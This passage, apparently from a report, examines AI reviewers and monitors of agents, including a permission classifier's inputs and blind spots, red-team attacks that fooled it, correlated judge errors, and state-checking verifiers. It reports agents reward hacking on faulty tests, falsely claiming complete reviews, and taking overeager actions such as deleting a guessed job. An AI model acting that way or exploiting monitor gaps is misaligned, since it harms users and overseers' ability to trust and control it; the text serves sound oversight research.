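Zhou also used the judge's independent answers as the training reward. The judge then accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy didn't improve much.

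Having the judge commit to a solution first helps only if the judge can do the task. In the coding experiment, it made the weakest judge worse, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. The task must also have an answer that can be compared exactly. A judge could work out from the order how much to refund, but there is no single correct apology to the customer. Andrade and colleagues' two-step method can handle such cases because the judge writes down expectations instead of an answer, but it offers no comparable limit on mistakes.

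Another option is to give the judge a correct answer from elsewhere. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested this on factual questions with a single right answer. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares, good answers judged correctly and bad answers judged correctly, so guessing scores 50%. The judge scored 64.5% with no help, 85.2% with the relevant background information, and 91.9% with the correct answer.

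For news summaries, a reference did not help the judge. A judge given a person's summary instead of the original article scored 55.2%, compared with 56.5% for a judge given neither. The judge with the person's summary also wrongly flagged 85% of the correct sentences, because a sentence can be true without appearing in that summary.

A reference also strongly influences the judge. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) studied models that check the values in an agent's tool calls, such as the amount in a call to refund $40. Working out a reference value from the full conversation history helped every judge. But when the researchers replaced the correct reference value with a wrong one, the judges tended to follow it. On two of the three benchmarks, they accepted 15 to 57 percentage points fewer correct values and 20 to 58 points more wrong ones. A shop should therefore take the expected refund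 from the order record rather than the agent's own summary, which would let the agent supply the value used to check its work.

### A classifier that never reads the agent's prose

Unlike a judge that reads everything, Anthropic's permission classifier for Claude Code receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, without the descriptions that the agent attaches to those calls.

Anthropic's engineers first tried other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because a shorter transcript is easier to read and contains less of the agent's own framing. The classifier missed the fewest when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic doesn't give figures for these comparisons, so it isn't clear how much the agent's prose worsened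 detection.

The agent still writes the commands and could put a reassuring comment or a misleading file name in one. The classifier is instructed to judge what a command would do. For example, if an agent saves a script and then runs it, the classifier has to evaluate the script as well as the command that starts it.

Most actions never reach the classifier. File reads, searches and edits inside the project folder go ahead without it, partly because developers can review and undo those edits later. The classifier handles riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests, in two stages.

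A fast filter, instructed to block if in doubt, gives a one-word verdict on each action. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the same model reviews the same material, reasoning step by step, and can overturn the flag. Anthropic measured the filter alone and the two stages together.

| | Ordinary tool calls wrongly flagged (10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (1,000) |
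|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The filter alone would have stopped 850 of the 10,000 ordinary calls. The reasoning stage cut that to about 40, but it also released dangerous actions that the filter had flagged, including five or six of the nine overeager actions that got through and about two thirds of the missed leaks. Some mistakes of this kind are unavoidable, because the reasoning stage can release an action but can't stop one that the filter has passed.

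The ordinary calls came from Anthropic's own staff. The 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed. The synthetic leaks included attempts to post sensitive data to a website, push code to an untrusted repository and hide passwords in web addresses. The miss rate may be lower for leaks because many of them look suspicious whatever the user asked for, whereas an overeager action is wrong only because the user didn't ask for it.

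A wrongly blocked action usually does little harm because the agent sees the refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

OpenAI made a different choice for its coding agent, Codex. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a separate reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. This reviewer has a better chance of seeing where an agent got an ID, but it also reads text that could sway its decision.

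*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and missed 9.7%. Anthropic's 17% miss rate came from real work rather than invented cases, so the two rates don't show which design is better. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead its reviewer into approving commands.

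### What the blindness costs

Without tool results, the classifier can't tell whether an agent looked up an identifier or invented it. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job". The agent searched the cluster (a group of shared computers), chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job could have belonged to someone else. The classifier is designed to block such an action because the user never named the target, but it would also block the action if the agent had found the right job.

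A rule in Anthropic's product documentation page *Choose a permission mode* covers a similar case. An agent may try to delete a whole folder using a variable, a placeholder whose value came from an earlier command's output. The classifier doesn't receive that output, so it can't determine which folder would be deleted, and it blocks the command by default. The user can clear the block by naming the exact folder, or the agent can write the folder's full path into the command. The classifier can then check what the agent would delete, but it still has no information about how the agent chose that folder.

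Most of the misses that Anthropic examined happened instead because the classifier misjudged what the user had agreed to. It read too much into vague requests and sometimes treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one later. The engineers tried rewording its instructions, but every fix they found did more harm than good.

Hiding the agent's prose doesn't prevent these misses, because the misleading evidence is in the user's own messages. Andrade and colleagues' judges also approved too often, even though they read no explanation from the agent. Removing the agent's argument keeps it from persuading the reviewer, but the reviewer's own reasoning can still lead to a wrong approval.

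User messages can also be unreliable. When an agent delegates part of its task to a second agent, the second agent receives its instructions as user messages, so anything the first agent asks for looks authorised, much like the bare claims in Hu's experiment. To prevent this, the classifier checks the assignment before the second agent starts, when it can still compare the assignment with what the real user wanted. When the second agent returns its work, the classifier reviews its full list of actions and adds a warning if something looks wrong.

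Prohibitions can get lost too. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks any push until the user lifts the ban, and the agent can't lift it by deciding that some condition has been met. But the classifier finds the ban by rereading the conversation. In a long session, Claude Code condenses older messages to save space, which can remove the ban. Anthropic recommends that users who need a guarantee set a fixed rule instead, which software enforces even if the ban is no longer in the conversation. This is close to Hu's remedy, because the important fact no longer depends on a summary including it.

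### Adding facts that the agent didn't write

Anthropic has since given the classifier some of the missing information without letting it read raw tool results. Some of these changes came out of tests by Apollo Research, a UK company that evaluates AI systems. Apollo's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot in which its staff tested what the classifier would miss, using attacks that included inserting failures of different severity into recordings of real coding sessions.

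Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context about the code it was protecting. For example, an agent might run a command that discards all unsaved changes in a project, which is harmless if there are none but could destroy a day's work if there are many. Before such a command, Claude Code itself now runs git status, which lists unsaved changes, and tells the classifier whether there are any. The agent doesn't write this information, and it is too limited to give an attacker much room to plant instructions.

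The classifier also receives information on whether a repository is public or private. Sending code to a team's private repository is routine, but sending it to a public one could be a leak. This information isn't always observed directly, since Anthropic's default setting has the classifier assume a repository is private unless its address and name suggest otherwise.

Apollo then tried a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic says the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across these attacks and the ones Apollo had shared with it.

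The result on the unseen attacks is more convincing, because Anthropic could have tuned the classifier to the attacks it had been given. The two results are also consistent, since a classifier that misses 12 attacks in 100, then catches six of those and newly misses about two others, ends up missing about eight. But Anthropic added new rules on handling data at the same time, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the observed facts.

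Developers can now give the classifier facts of their own by attaching a note to a tool's result. The classifier receives the note but not the result. If the shop used Claude Code for its refunds, its software could look up order 1187 and add a note that the order belongs to this customer and has no earlier refund. The note would show that the agent hadn't invented the order number. The shop's software should write such notes from its own records, because a note that copied text from a customer's email would give an attacker another way to get text to the classifier.

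The 7% miss rate comes from attacks designed to fool the classifier, so it can't replace the 17% miss rate on real overeager actions. Better information about the repository may not reduce that 17% much, since it doesn't show what the user agreed to.

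## When the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the agent

A reviewer that can't see the agent's argument can still make the same mistake on its own. Suppose the shop refunds damage that customers report within 14 days of delivery, and the customer with order 1187 reported it after 16 days. The agent takes "14 days" to mean working days and refunds the $40. A second copy of the same model may well read the policy the same way when it reviews the refund. Its approval would then not be an independent check on the agent's reading of the policy.

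### What shared errors cost

Let p be the share of tasks the agent gets wrong, q the share on which the reviewer's verdict is wrong, and r the correlation between their errors. If r is 0, the reviewer is no more likely to slip on the agent's mistakes than on anything else. If r is 1, the two go wrong on exactly the same tasks. The share of tasks on which both are wrong is

both wrong = pq + r × √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

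The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared errors. Dividing the total by p gives the reviewer's miss rate.

Suppose p and q are both 0.1, so that pq is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09. If r is 0, the agent and the reviewer are both wrong on 1% of tasks, and the reviewer misses 10% of the agent's errors. If r is 0.6, both are wrong on 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4% of tasks, and the reviewer misses 64% of the agent's errors.

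| Correlation | Agent's errors missed | Good work wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 7% |
| 0.6 | 64% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 1% |

The reviewer is right 90% of the time in every row. A team that measured only overall accuracy couldn't tell these reviewers apart, and might prefer the last one because it raises few false alarms.

A more accurate reviewer can miss more of the agent's errors. A reviewer that is wrong on only 5% of tasks, but whose errors correlate with the agent's at r = 0.6, would miss 44% of them. One that is wrong on 20% of tasks but errs independently of the agent would miss 20%, although it would also flag a fifth of the good work.

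Zhou's limit on judges that work out their own answer also relies on independence. A judge can exceed it if the problems the agent gets wrong are also unusually hard for the judge.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. One way to make critical software more reliable is to have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions, and take a vote. The method works best if the versions fail independently.

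Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without working together. Most of the programs were very reliable, but at least two of them failed on the same input in 1,255 of a million tests, far more often than if their failures had been independent. The students had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

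Language models probably have more in common than those students did, since their developers train them on much of the same text.

### How alike the mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

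Some of this excess may come from the questions, because a good examiner writes wrong options that tempt everybody. This doesn't make a reviewer more useful, since it will fall for the same tempting mistakes as the agent.

The 60% is not the r in the formula, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that is closer to it. They start from an older one:

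similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would agree on 82% of questions by chance (81% both right and 1% both wrong). If they actually agree on 92.8%, their similarity is (0.928 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.6. For two models with the same error rate, the similarity equals r. Goel and colleagues refine this measure by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability that each model gives to each option.

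They applied the refined measure to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar ability from other developers, and found that similarity rose with ability. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, even when they come from different companies and have different designs. This is a problem for AI oversight because the models a company would most like to use as reviewers are the ones most likely to make the same mistakes as its best agent.

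Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old. A newer paper, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), found that two kinds of judge, ordinary language models and products called decision models, also made overlapping errors. The overlap remained when the researchers switched to each vendor's more expensive models. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when set to high effort. But the paper counted disagreement with human raters as an error, and the raters may have followed conventions that nobody had explained to the models.

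### Judges that favour their own kind

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without seeing a reference answer. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. It therefore rated the weaker model higher, since Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions, where the researchers knew the answers.

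Across all nine judges, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received averaged 0.84. Models similar to the judge might score higher simply because they are better, so the researchers controlled for accuracy. The correlations then fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, which is still substantial.

A judge with no reference answer has to rely on its own, so it marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. This can happen with little or no favouritism. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a right answer as wrong when its own answer is mistaken. Choosing a judge from outside the set of models being tested removes the most obvious case, a model grading itself, but the judge can still make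 the same mistakes as the models it grades.

### A model that checks itself

The reviewer most similar to an agent is the same model. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) had GPT-4 solve puzzles, criticise its own solutions and try again, for up to 15 rounds. They compared this with a sound checker, a program that accepts every correct solution and rejects every incorrect one.

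In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it has to give connected points different colours, and in Blocksworld, it has to plan how to stack blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same task as Blocksworld with the words disguised. There were 100 problems of each type.

| | One attempt | Model criticises itself | Sound checker answers "right" or "wrong" | Sound checker, no feedback, up to 15 attempts |
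|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

Self-criticism lowered the score in three of the four domains, but with 100 problems in each, only the fall in graph colouring is clearly more than noise. The gains from the sound checker are much larger. In the last column, the model received no criticism and kept answering the same question until the checker accepted an answer. It did about as well as with feedback, so most of the benefit came from having many guesses and a reliable way to recognise a correct one.

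Shared errors also do not explain the failure in graph colouring. In a separate test of its verdicts, GPT-4 accepted only 25 of 382 wrong colourings but rejected 113 of 118 correct ones. A model that reviews this way discards its correct answers and is left with worse ones when time runs out.

Part of this result doesn't hold for newer models. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on Blocksworld from 49.8% to 89.3% using only the model's own criticism. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 68% to 89.5%. On a harder set of delivery-planning problems, Gemini improved from 18.9% to 32.8%. The smaller Gemma-2 27B didn't improve on Blocksworld.

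The instructions probably mattered as much as the model. Bohnet and colleagues gave the critic the full rules and told it to go through the plan action by action, check that each action was allowed, and write down the resulting state. When they also took a majority vote over five critiques, the results came close to those with a sound checker. Self-criticism can therefore work when the rules are explicit and the model can apply them one at a time, but few refund policies meet those conditions.

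These were 2024 models, and newer ones are harder to improve this way. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from reviewing their own answers. One likely reason is that they had already checked the answers while writing them. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models, compared with 1% to 2% of those from older families.

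Agents check their work as they go, but they still aren't good at it. *CLI-Universe* (2026) sorted failures on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, by their main cause. A missing or incorrect check was the main cause of 47% of failures for the GPT model tested, and a check too shallow to catch the problem was the main cause of 36% for the Opus model. Another GPT model did the sorting, so the exact shares are uncertain.

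### Three models judging a proof

An open mathematical problem may have no answer key or checking program, and a panel of models can seem like the best alternative. Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *VIVA LA VIDA*, built such a system to study a coding theory question about how much of a two-way exchange an adversary can erase before the message is lost. One model wrote proofs, and a proof counted as successful only if GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all approved it.

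Over three runs lasting 186 hours, 12 attempts reached the panel and none passed. In ten of the 36 reviews, Claude's reply couldn't be read or the connection returned an error, and the software recorded a rejection. Because approval had to be unanimous, ten of the 12 attempts would have failed even if the proof had been perfect. The system had no "cannot tell" verdict, so these failures looked like ordinary rejections and its operators saw nothing wrong.

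In three cases Gemini approved a proof that GPT rejected. It called one of these proofs "mathematically rigorous, complete". A system with Gemini as its only reviewer would have reported the problem solved three times. Gemini had also written 10 of the 12 attempts, so at least one of its three approvals was for its own work.

Xu and colleagues conclude that having different models on the panel was essential. The case is suggestive, but no expert examined the three disputed proofs, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of using a second model from the effect of trying again. A second run of GPT-5.4 might have disagreed with the first just as often.

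Rejected proofs caused a further problem. The system saved useful results from both proofs and reviews in a library for later attempts. Of the 93 results it added, 24 came from reviews, all of which had rejected the proof. In one case, a reviewer derived the value 3/7 from a proof's own equation, and the library stored it without noting that the proof had been rejected. About 12% of the library's replies to later queries cited at least one result from a review, but nobody measured whether that did any harm.

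### A manager from the same model

*Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes part of an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small shop in the company's offices. The shopkeeper had been too generous with customers, so Anthropic added a second Claude agent as its manager to keep it to its financial goals. The manager refused some requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved many more.

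One shop with one manager is too little evidence to establish the cause. The manager may have had poor instructions, or some of the requests may have been reasonable. But the developers had trained both agents to be helpful, and a manager that is also too willing to grant requests is a poor choice for correcting the shopkeeper.

### Reviews that skip files

A reviewer who never looks at the evidence can also miss what the agent missed. In the file-review tests by Smyth and colleagues, agents often left files unopened, then either reported a complete review or didn't mention the files they had skipped. The researchers had planted defects in the files, which makes it possible to see what the agents missed by skipping some of them.

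Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the lines that revealed it had appeared in their tool results, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Agents that had opened every file missed 32.4% of the defects, while those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%. Agents that admitted to a partial review missed 76.8%, but anyone reading their reports knew that there was more to check.

The files fit into every model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so the agents had room to read them all. More capable models did not report their gaps more honestly.

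In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent directs. Requiring subagents increased the share of runs in which every file was opened, but it did not improve disclosure. Among the reviews that were still incomplete, 83% to 100%, depending on the model, did not disclose the gap. The researchers quote the safety document for Claude Opus 5, in which Anthropic acknowledges that the model sometimes passes on subagents' claims without verifying them.

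The rates would probably be lower in easier work. The researchers used only five scenarios, and made them demanding because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Still, a company that uses an agent as a reviewer should use a short script to get its list of opened files from the tool log, rather than take it from the review.

### After a wrong acceptance

So far, each missed error has counted as one bad result. When agents can see one another's work, it can lead to many more.

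Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each had one faulty test, so no correct program could pass every test. Vaid told the agents not to write code to fit the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Software labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty test. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

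Seeing the cheat explains only part of the rise from 7% to 94%. The team instructions also explained that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and that sentence alone led 30 of 68 lone agents (44%) to cheat. In a later experiment, adding one accepted cheat to the record raised the rate from 44% to 96%. GPT-4.1's rate also rose, from 9% to 86%. But Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

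Correcting the mistake afterwards helped only partly. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% of agents still copied the cheat. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better before the cheat was accepted. With the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record had no label on the cheat, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted.

Correctly rejecting a cheat didn't always stop the next agent from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer replaced the automatic label and approved only one of 172 cheats. The next agents could still read the rejected code and learn from it a method that passed the tests, and 59 of the 172 (34%) cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether it helps to remove rejected cheats from the record, which seems worth doing in any case.

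The habit also carried over to new problems, but mostly within a single conversation. Among agents given a second problem and an empty record, 70% cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting a new agent for each task is therefore an easy precaution.

All of these experiments used programming tasks with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. We don't know how often a cheat would appear and spread in a real company. But the results are a good reason to make a reviewer stricter when other agents will build on the work it accepts.

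### Which remedies have evidence behind them

A common suggestion is to use a reviewer from a different model family. Lu and colleagues provide the best direct evidence for it. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and calculated how much a reviewer would help if the first model kept answering until the reviewer accepted something:

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − first model's accuracy

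Reviewing helped least when a model reviewed its own work, slightly more when the reviewer was another model from the same family, and most when it came from a different family. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the reviewer accepted. Reviewing also helped more in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, where a reviewer can't work out a fact it hasn't learned.

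The problems were short, though, and the largest model had 72 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Other evidence suggests that the benefit is modest. In the first leaderboard that Kim and colleagues studied, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than two from different companies, after allowing for accuracy, so changing supplier would leave most of the 60% agreement. In the second leaderboard, sharing a company added about seven points and sharing a basic design added about eight.

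The reviewer doesn't always need to be a different model, either. The reviewer that rejected 171 of Vaid's 172 cheats was GPT-5.6 Luna, the same model that had cheated so readily. It could compare the code with a written rule, so it didn't need to solve anything that the workers couldn't. Using the same model matters most when the mistake comes from a mistaken assumption in the model, as with the 14 days.

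A company can measure how independent its reviewer is by giving the agent some tasks with known answers, having the reviewer judge the results, and counting how often both are wrong. It can then calculate r from the formula. A few dozen agent errors would be enough to tell a reviewer that misses 10% of them from one that misses 64%.

Giving the reviewer different information is promising, but researchers have tested it less directly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of them, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 60 of those no agent acted on it. In one run, an agent checking the distances to some gyms noted that the figures were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

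A language model estimated that an independent judge that read the unused evidence could have caught the problem in 74% of the failures, but nobody reran the tasks with such a judge. The same model did the rest of the analysis. The sample also leaves out every run that succeeded because the agent noticed the evidence, so 60 out of 68 is a poor guide to how often agents ignore evidence in general.

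The planted defects are better evidence, since agents reported 83.2% of the defects in lines they had read and almost none of the others. *VReAct* (2026), a small pilot with an 8-billion-parameter model, also attributes its judges' weak performance to their setup. The judge was the same model as the agent and saw the same tool outputs, so it was least reliable where the agent was least reliable.

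The evidence for giving reviewers tools is strongest when the tool can determine whether an answer is correct, as the sound checkers did in the puzzle experiments. Most tasks have no such checker, and reviewers must still interpret the facts that other tools supply. StateAct's final check, for example, could read the files directly but still tended to repeat the agent's mistakes.

For order 1187, a reviewer with database access could confirm that the parcel arrived 16 days before the complaint. This check would catch an agent that had the delivery date wrong, but not one that counted working days if the reviewer counted them too. To catch that mistake, the shop would have to write down whether it meant calendar days or working days.

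## Turning an agent's claims into checks

Reading an agent's explanation can sway a reviewer, but without it the reviewer may not know what to check, such as the customer's photo in the case of order 1187. To avoid both problems, several systems from 2026 have a model read the agent's account to find out what to check, then base the verdict on the results of those checks.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents the most fully worked-out design. Its verifier receives the task, the record of the agent's tool calls and results, the agent's final answer, the files and data it left behind and, if available, a snapshot from before the agent started. Six separate language-model roles propose, run and review checks. An ordinary program passes material between them and decides the verdict by fixed rules, so no model can award a pass.

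### Deciding what to check

An extractor splits the agent's account into claims that a check could prove false, and notes which claims depend on others. For order 1187, the claims might be that the photo shows a cracked lid, that the policy covers cracked lids, and that the refund is therefore within policy. A program adds an entry for each recorded tool call, so a claim about a past action can point to a recorded event instead of the agent's description. The extractor finishes before any check runs, so the results can't affect which claims it lists.

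The final claim, that the agent did what the task asked, is checked differently. A compiler writes its requirements using only the task and basic information about the starting state, without access to the agent's message, the record or the finished work. Otherwise, an agent could narrow its goal, for example from "fix the program" to "pass the tests provided", and the verifier would check only the easier goal.

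Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, arrived at the same rule by trial and error. When a single model call both wrote the criteria and scored the run, it tended to write criteria that fitted what the agent had done. They also found that models add requirements that aren't in the task. For a task to find a concert on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify, an early version of their verifier also required ticket information and web links, and it marked a run as failed for lacking them.

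Sun and colleagues added a critic to catch both kinds of mistake. It looks for a situation in which every requirement holds but the task isn't done, which means a requirement is missing. For example, if the only requirement were "a $40 refund exists on order 1187", it would hold even if the agent had issued two $40 refunds. The critic also looks for a situation in which the task is done but a requirement fails, which means the list is too strict. The compiler has up to four rounds to repair the list, and if the critic still finds a problem after that, the claim stays unverified.

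### Record evidence and state evidence

For each requirement, one model proposes a check, another runs it, and a third reviews whether the check was adequate and run correctly. The check might be a test, a file inspection, a calculation or a formal proof. It can show that the requirement is met or that it isn't. It can also be unavailable because the environment doesn't allow it, or fail because something crashed or the reviewer rejected it.

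Each requirement also specifies the kind of evidence it needs. Record evidence consists of the recorded tool calls and their results. State evidence (the paper calls it "world" evidence) comes from inspecting what the agent delivered. For example, a "success" message from the refund tool in the transcript is record evidence, while the payment provider's response to a query from the monitor is state evidence. Record evidence can't confirm or refute a requirement that needs state evidence.

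The program then applies these rules to the final claim:

| Results of the checks | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A conclusive check refutes a mandatory requirement | Refuted |
| All requirements hold, at least one on state evidence, and every check is conclusive | Verified |
| The same, but some checks give only limited evidence | Supported |
| Everything tested holds, but some requirements are untestable in this environment | Partial |
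| All requirements hold, but only on record evidence | Unverified |
| A check fails, and nothing is refuted | Unverified |

A result backed only by the record is still unverified, because a tool can report a change it never made and a later step can undo an earlier one.

A weakness of the rule is that a single requirement with state evidence is enough to move the verdict out of "unverified". The verdict's reliability therefore depends heavily on whether the compiler correctly decides which requirements need state evidence.

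Some requirements can only be checked in the record. For example, the shop's database doesn't show whether the agent read the refund policy before paying. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, compared verifiers on 411 criteria about how an agent had worked, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and catch rate. Their own verifier, which searches both the record and the final state, scored 0.97. The strongest rival, which checked only the final state, scored 0.90.

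Comparing the two sources can also reveal errors that neither would show alone. In one of their examples, an agent's saved report gives a month's Amazon spending as $1,147, but the account data it had retrieved adds up to $1,832.48. Their verifier requires every claim to cite a source and rejects any claim whose source it can't retrieve, such as a claim that the agent had emailed the report.

*Veritas* (2026) has models write checks and instructs them to judge a requirement by the system state wherever the state can settle it, regardless of what the agent said or did. It also instructs them to skip requirements that the evidence can't settle. Sun and colleagues' "partial" verdict seems better here, because readers can see from it that something went unchecked.

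### From claim to verdict on order 1187

Suppose the agent writes, "The photo shows a cracked lid, so the refund is within policy. I have refunded $40." The shop's policy now explicitly gives customers 14 calendar days to report damage, and this customer took 16. The compiler uses the policy and the shop's instructions, not the agent's message.

| Requirement | Evidence needed | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
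| Exactly one completed refund of $40 on order 1187 | State | Query the payment provider | Holds |
| Customer reported the damage within 14 calendar days | State | Compare the delivery and complaint dates | Refuted: 16 days |
| No change to any other order | State | Compare the orders with the earlier snapshot | Holds |
| Agent looked up the policy before paying | Record | Find both tool calls and compare their order | Holds |

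The verdict is "refuted", although the agent did issue the refund and may have been right about the lid. If the customer had reported the damage after ten days, every check would pass and the verdict would be "verified". In that ten-day case, the verdict would change to "unverified" if the query to the provider timed out, or to "partial" if the monitor had no access to the provider. The refund tool's success message would not change either of these last two verdicts.

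The verifier would also open the photo. If it belonged to another customer, the claim about the lid would fail, and so would the argument based on it. But the verdict on the refund would not change, because an agent can reach the right result for a bad reason. For the photo to affect that verdict, the shop would have to make a valid photo one of the requirements.

The procedure also can't supply a policy the shop never wrote down. If the policy still read only "14 days", the compiler could interpret that as working days, as the agent did, and so could the critic, which is usually the same model.

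### Choosing among five attempts

Sun and colleagues tested the verifier on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, using five recorded attempts at each. The benchmark had already graded all 445 attempts. They replayed each agent's commands in the task's official environment to recover the state the agent left behind. The verifier then ranked the five attempts. On 50 tasks every attempt had passed and on three every attempt had failed, so the ranking could affect the result on only 36.

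They compared it with *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), which reads transcripts but never inspects the result. A model reads two attempts side by side and scores each from 1 to 20 on whether it meets the specification, gives the right output and is free of signs of error. Where possible, the method averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, which avoids most ties. A tournament of these comparisons picks the winner.

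| Verifier | Model | Tasks with mixed results (36) | All tasks (89) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only, written scores | GPT-5.6 Luna | 24 | 74 |
| Transcript only, score probabilities | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 28 | about 78 |
| State-inspecting | GPT-5.6 Luna | 30 | 80 |

With the same model, the verifier that inspected the state chose a passing attempt on six more tasks than the other verifier. This is encouraging, but 36 tasks is a small sample. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 68% to 92% for the state-inspecting verifier and 50% to 80% for the other. The totals also don't show how many tasks the two differed on. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if the state-inspecting verifier did better on six tasks and worse on none, but quite plausible if it did better on nine and worse on three.

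Two details of the test also favour the state-inspecting verifier. First, the transcript method had to run without its main feature because GPT-5.6 Luna doesn't expose its score probabilities. In its best published form, with another model, the transcript method was only about two tasks behind. Second, the scoring counted a success if any of the attempts tied for first place had passed. The state-inspecting verifier's short-scale verdicts tie more easily than decimal scores, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 30 successes involved a tie.

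Still, there is good reason to expect an advantage. Of the 180 transcript scores on these tasks, 139 fell between 0.45 and 0.55, so tiny differences often decided the winner. Kwok and colleagues give an example in which two agents had to speed up a database query. One compared the old and new queries on the real database, while the other made a new database instead. The model reading the transcripts identified this difference but treated it as minor, and ranked the correct attempt higher in 77 of 100 repeats. A verifier with access to the database could run both queries and compare the answers.

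### The six wrong choices

In two of the six misses, the verifier passed a failed attempt because its checks relied on state that the agent itself had produced. In one task, the agent had to recover a database. The verifier used the agent's repaired database as the standard for the correct data, so the agent's result matched.

The same thing happened when an agent had to rank documents by similarity to a query and report the fifth. The agent got the ranking wrong, but the verifier returned "verified" because the reported document matched the agent's own ranking. A verifier would make the same mistake with order 1187 if it looked up the correct refund in a note that the agent had added to the order. That note would count as state evidence even though the agent wrote it.

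On two more tasks, the verifier read part of the task too literally and rejected the only attempt that had passed. In one such case, a video-processing task named three software packages that the program could use, and the verifier rejected a good solution because it also imported sys, a standard Python module.

On the last two, the verifier couldn't run the checks that mattered. Checking outlines of cells in an image, for instance, required an image model that its sandbox couldn't run. The verifier therefore marked every attempt "unverified", and the choice among them depended on a weak tie-breaker.

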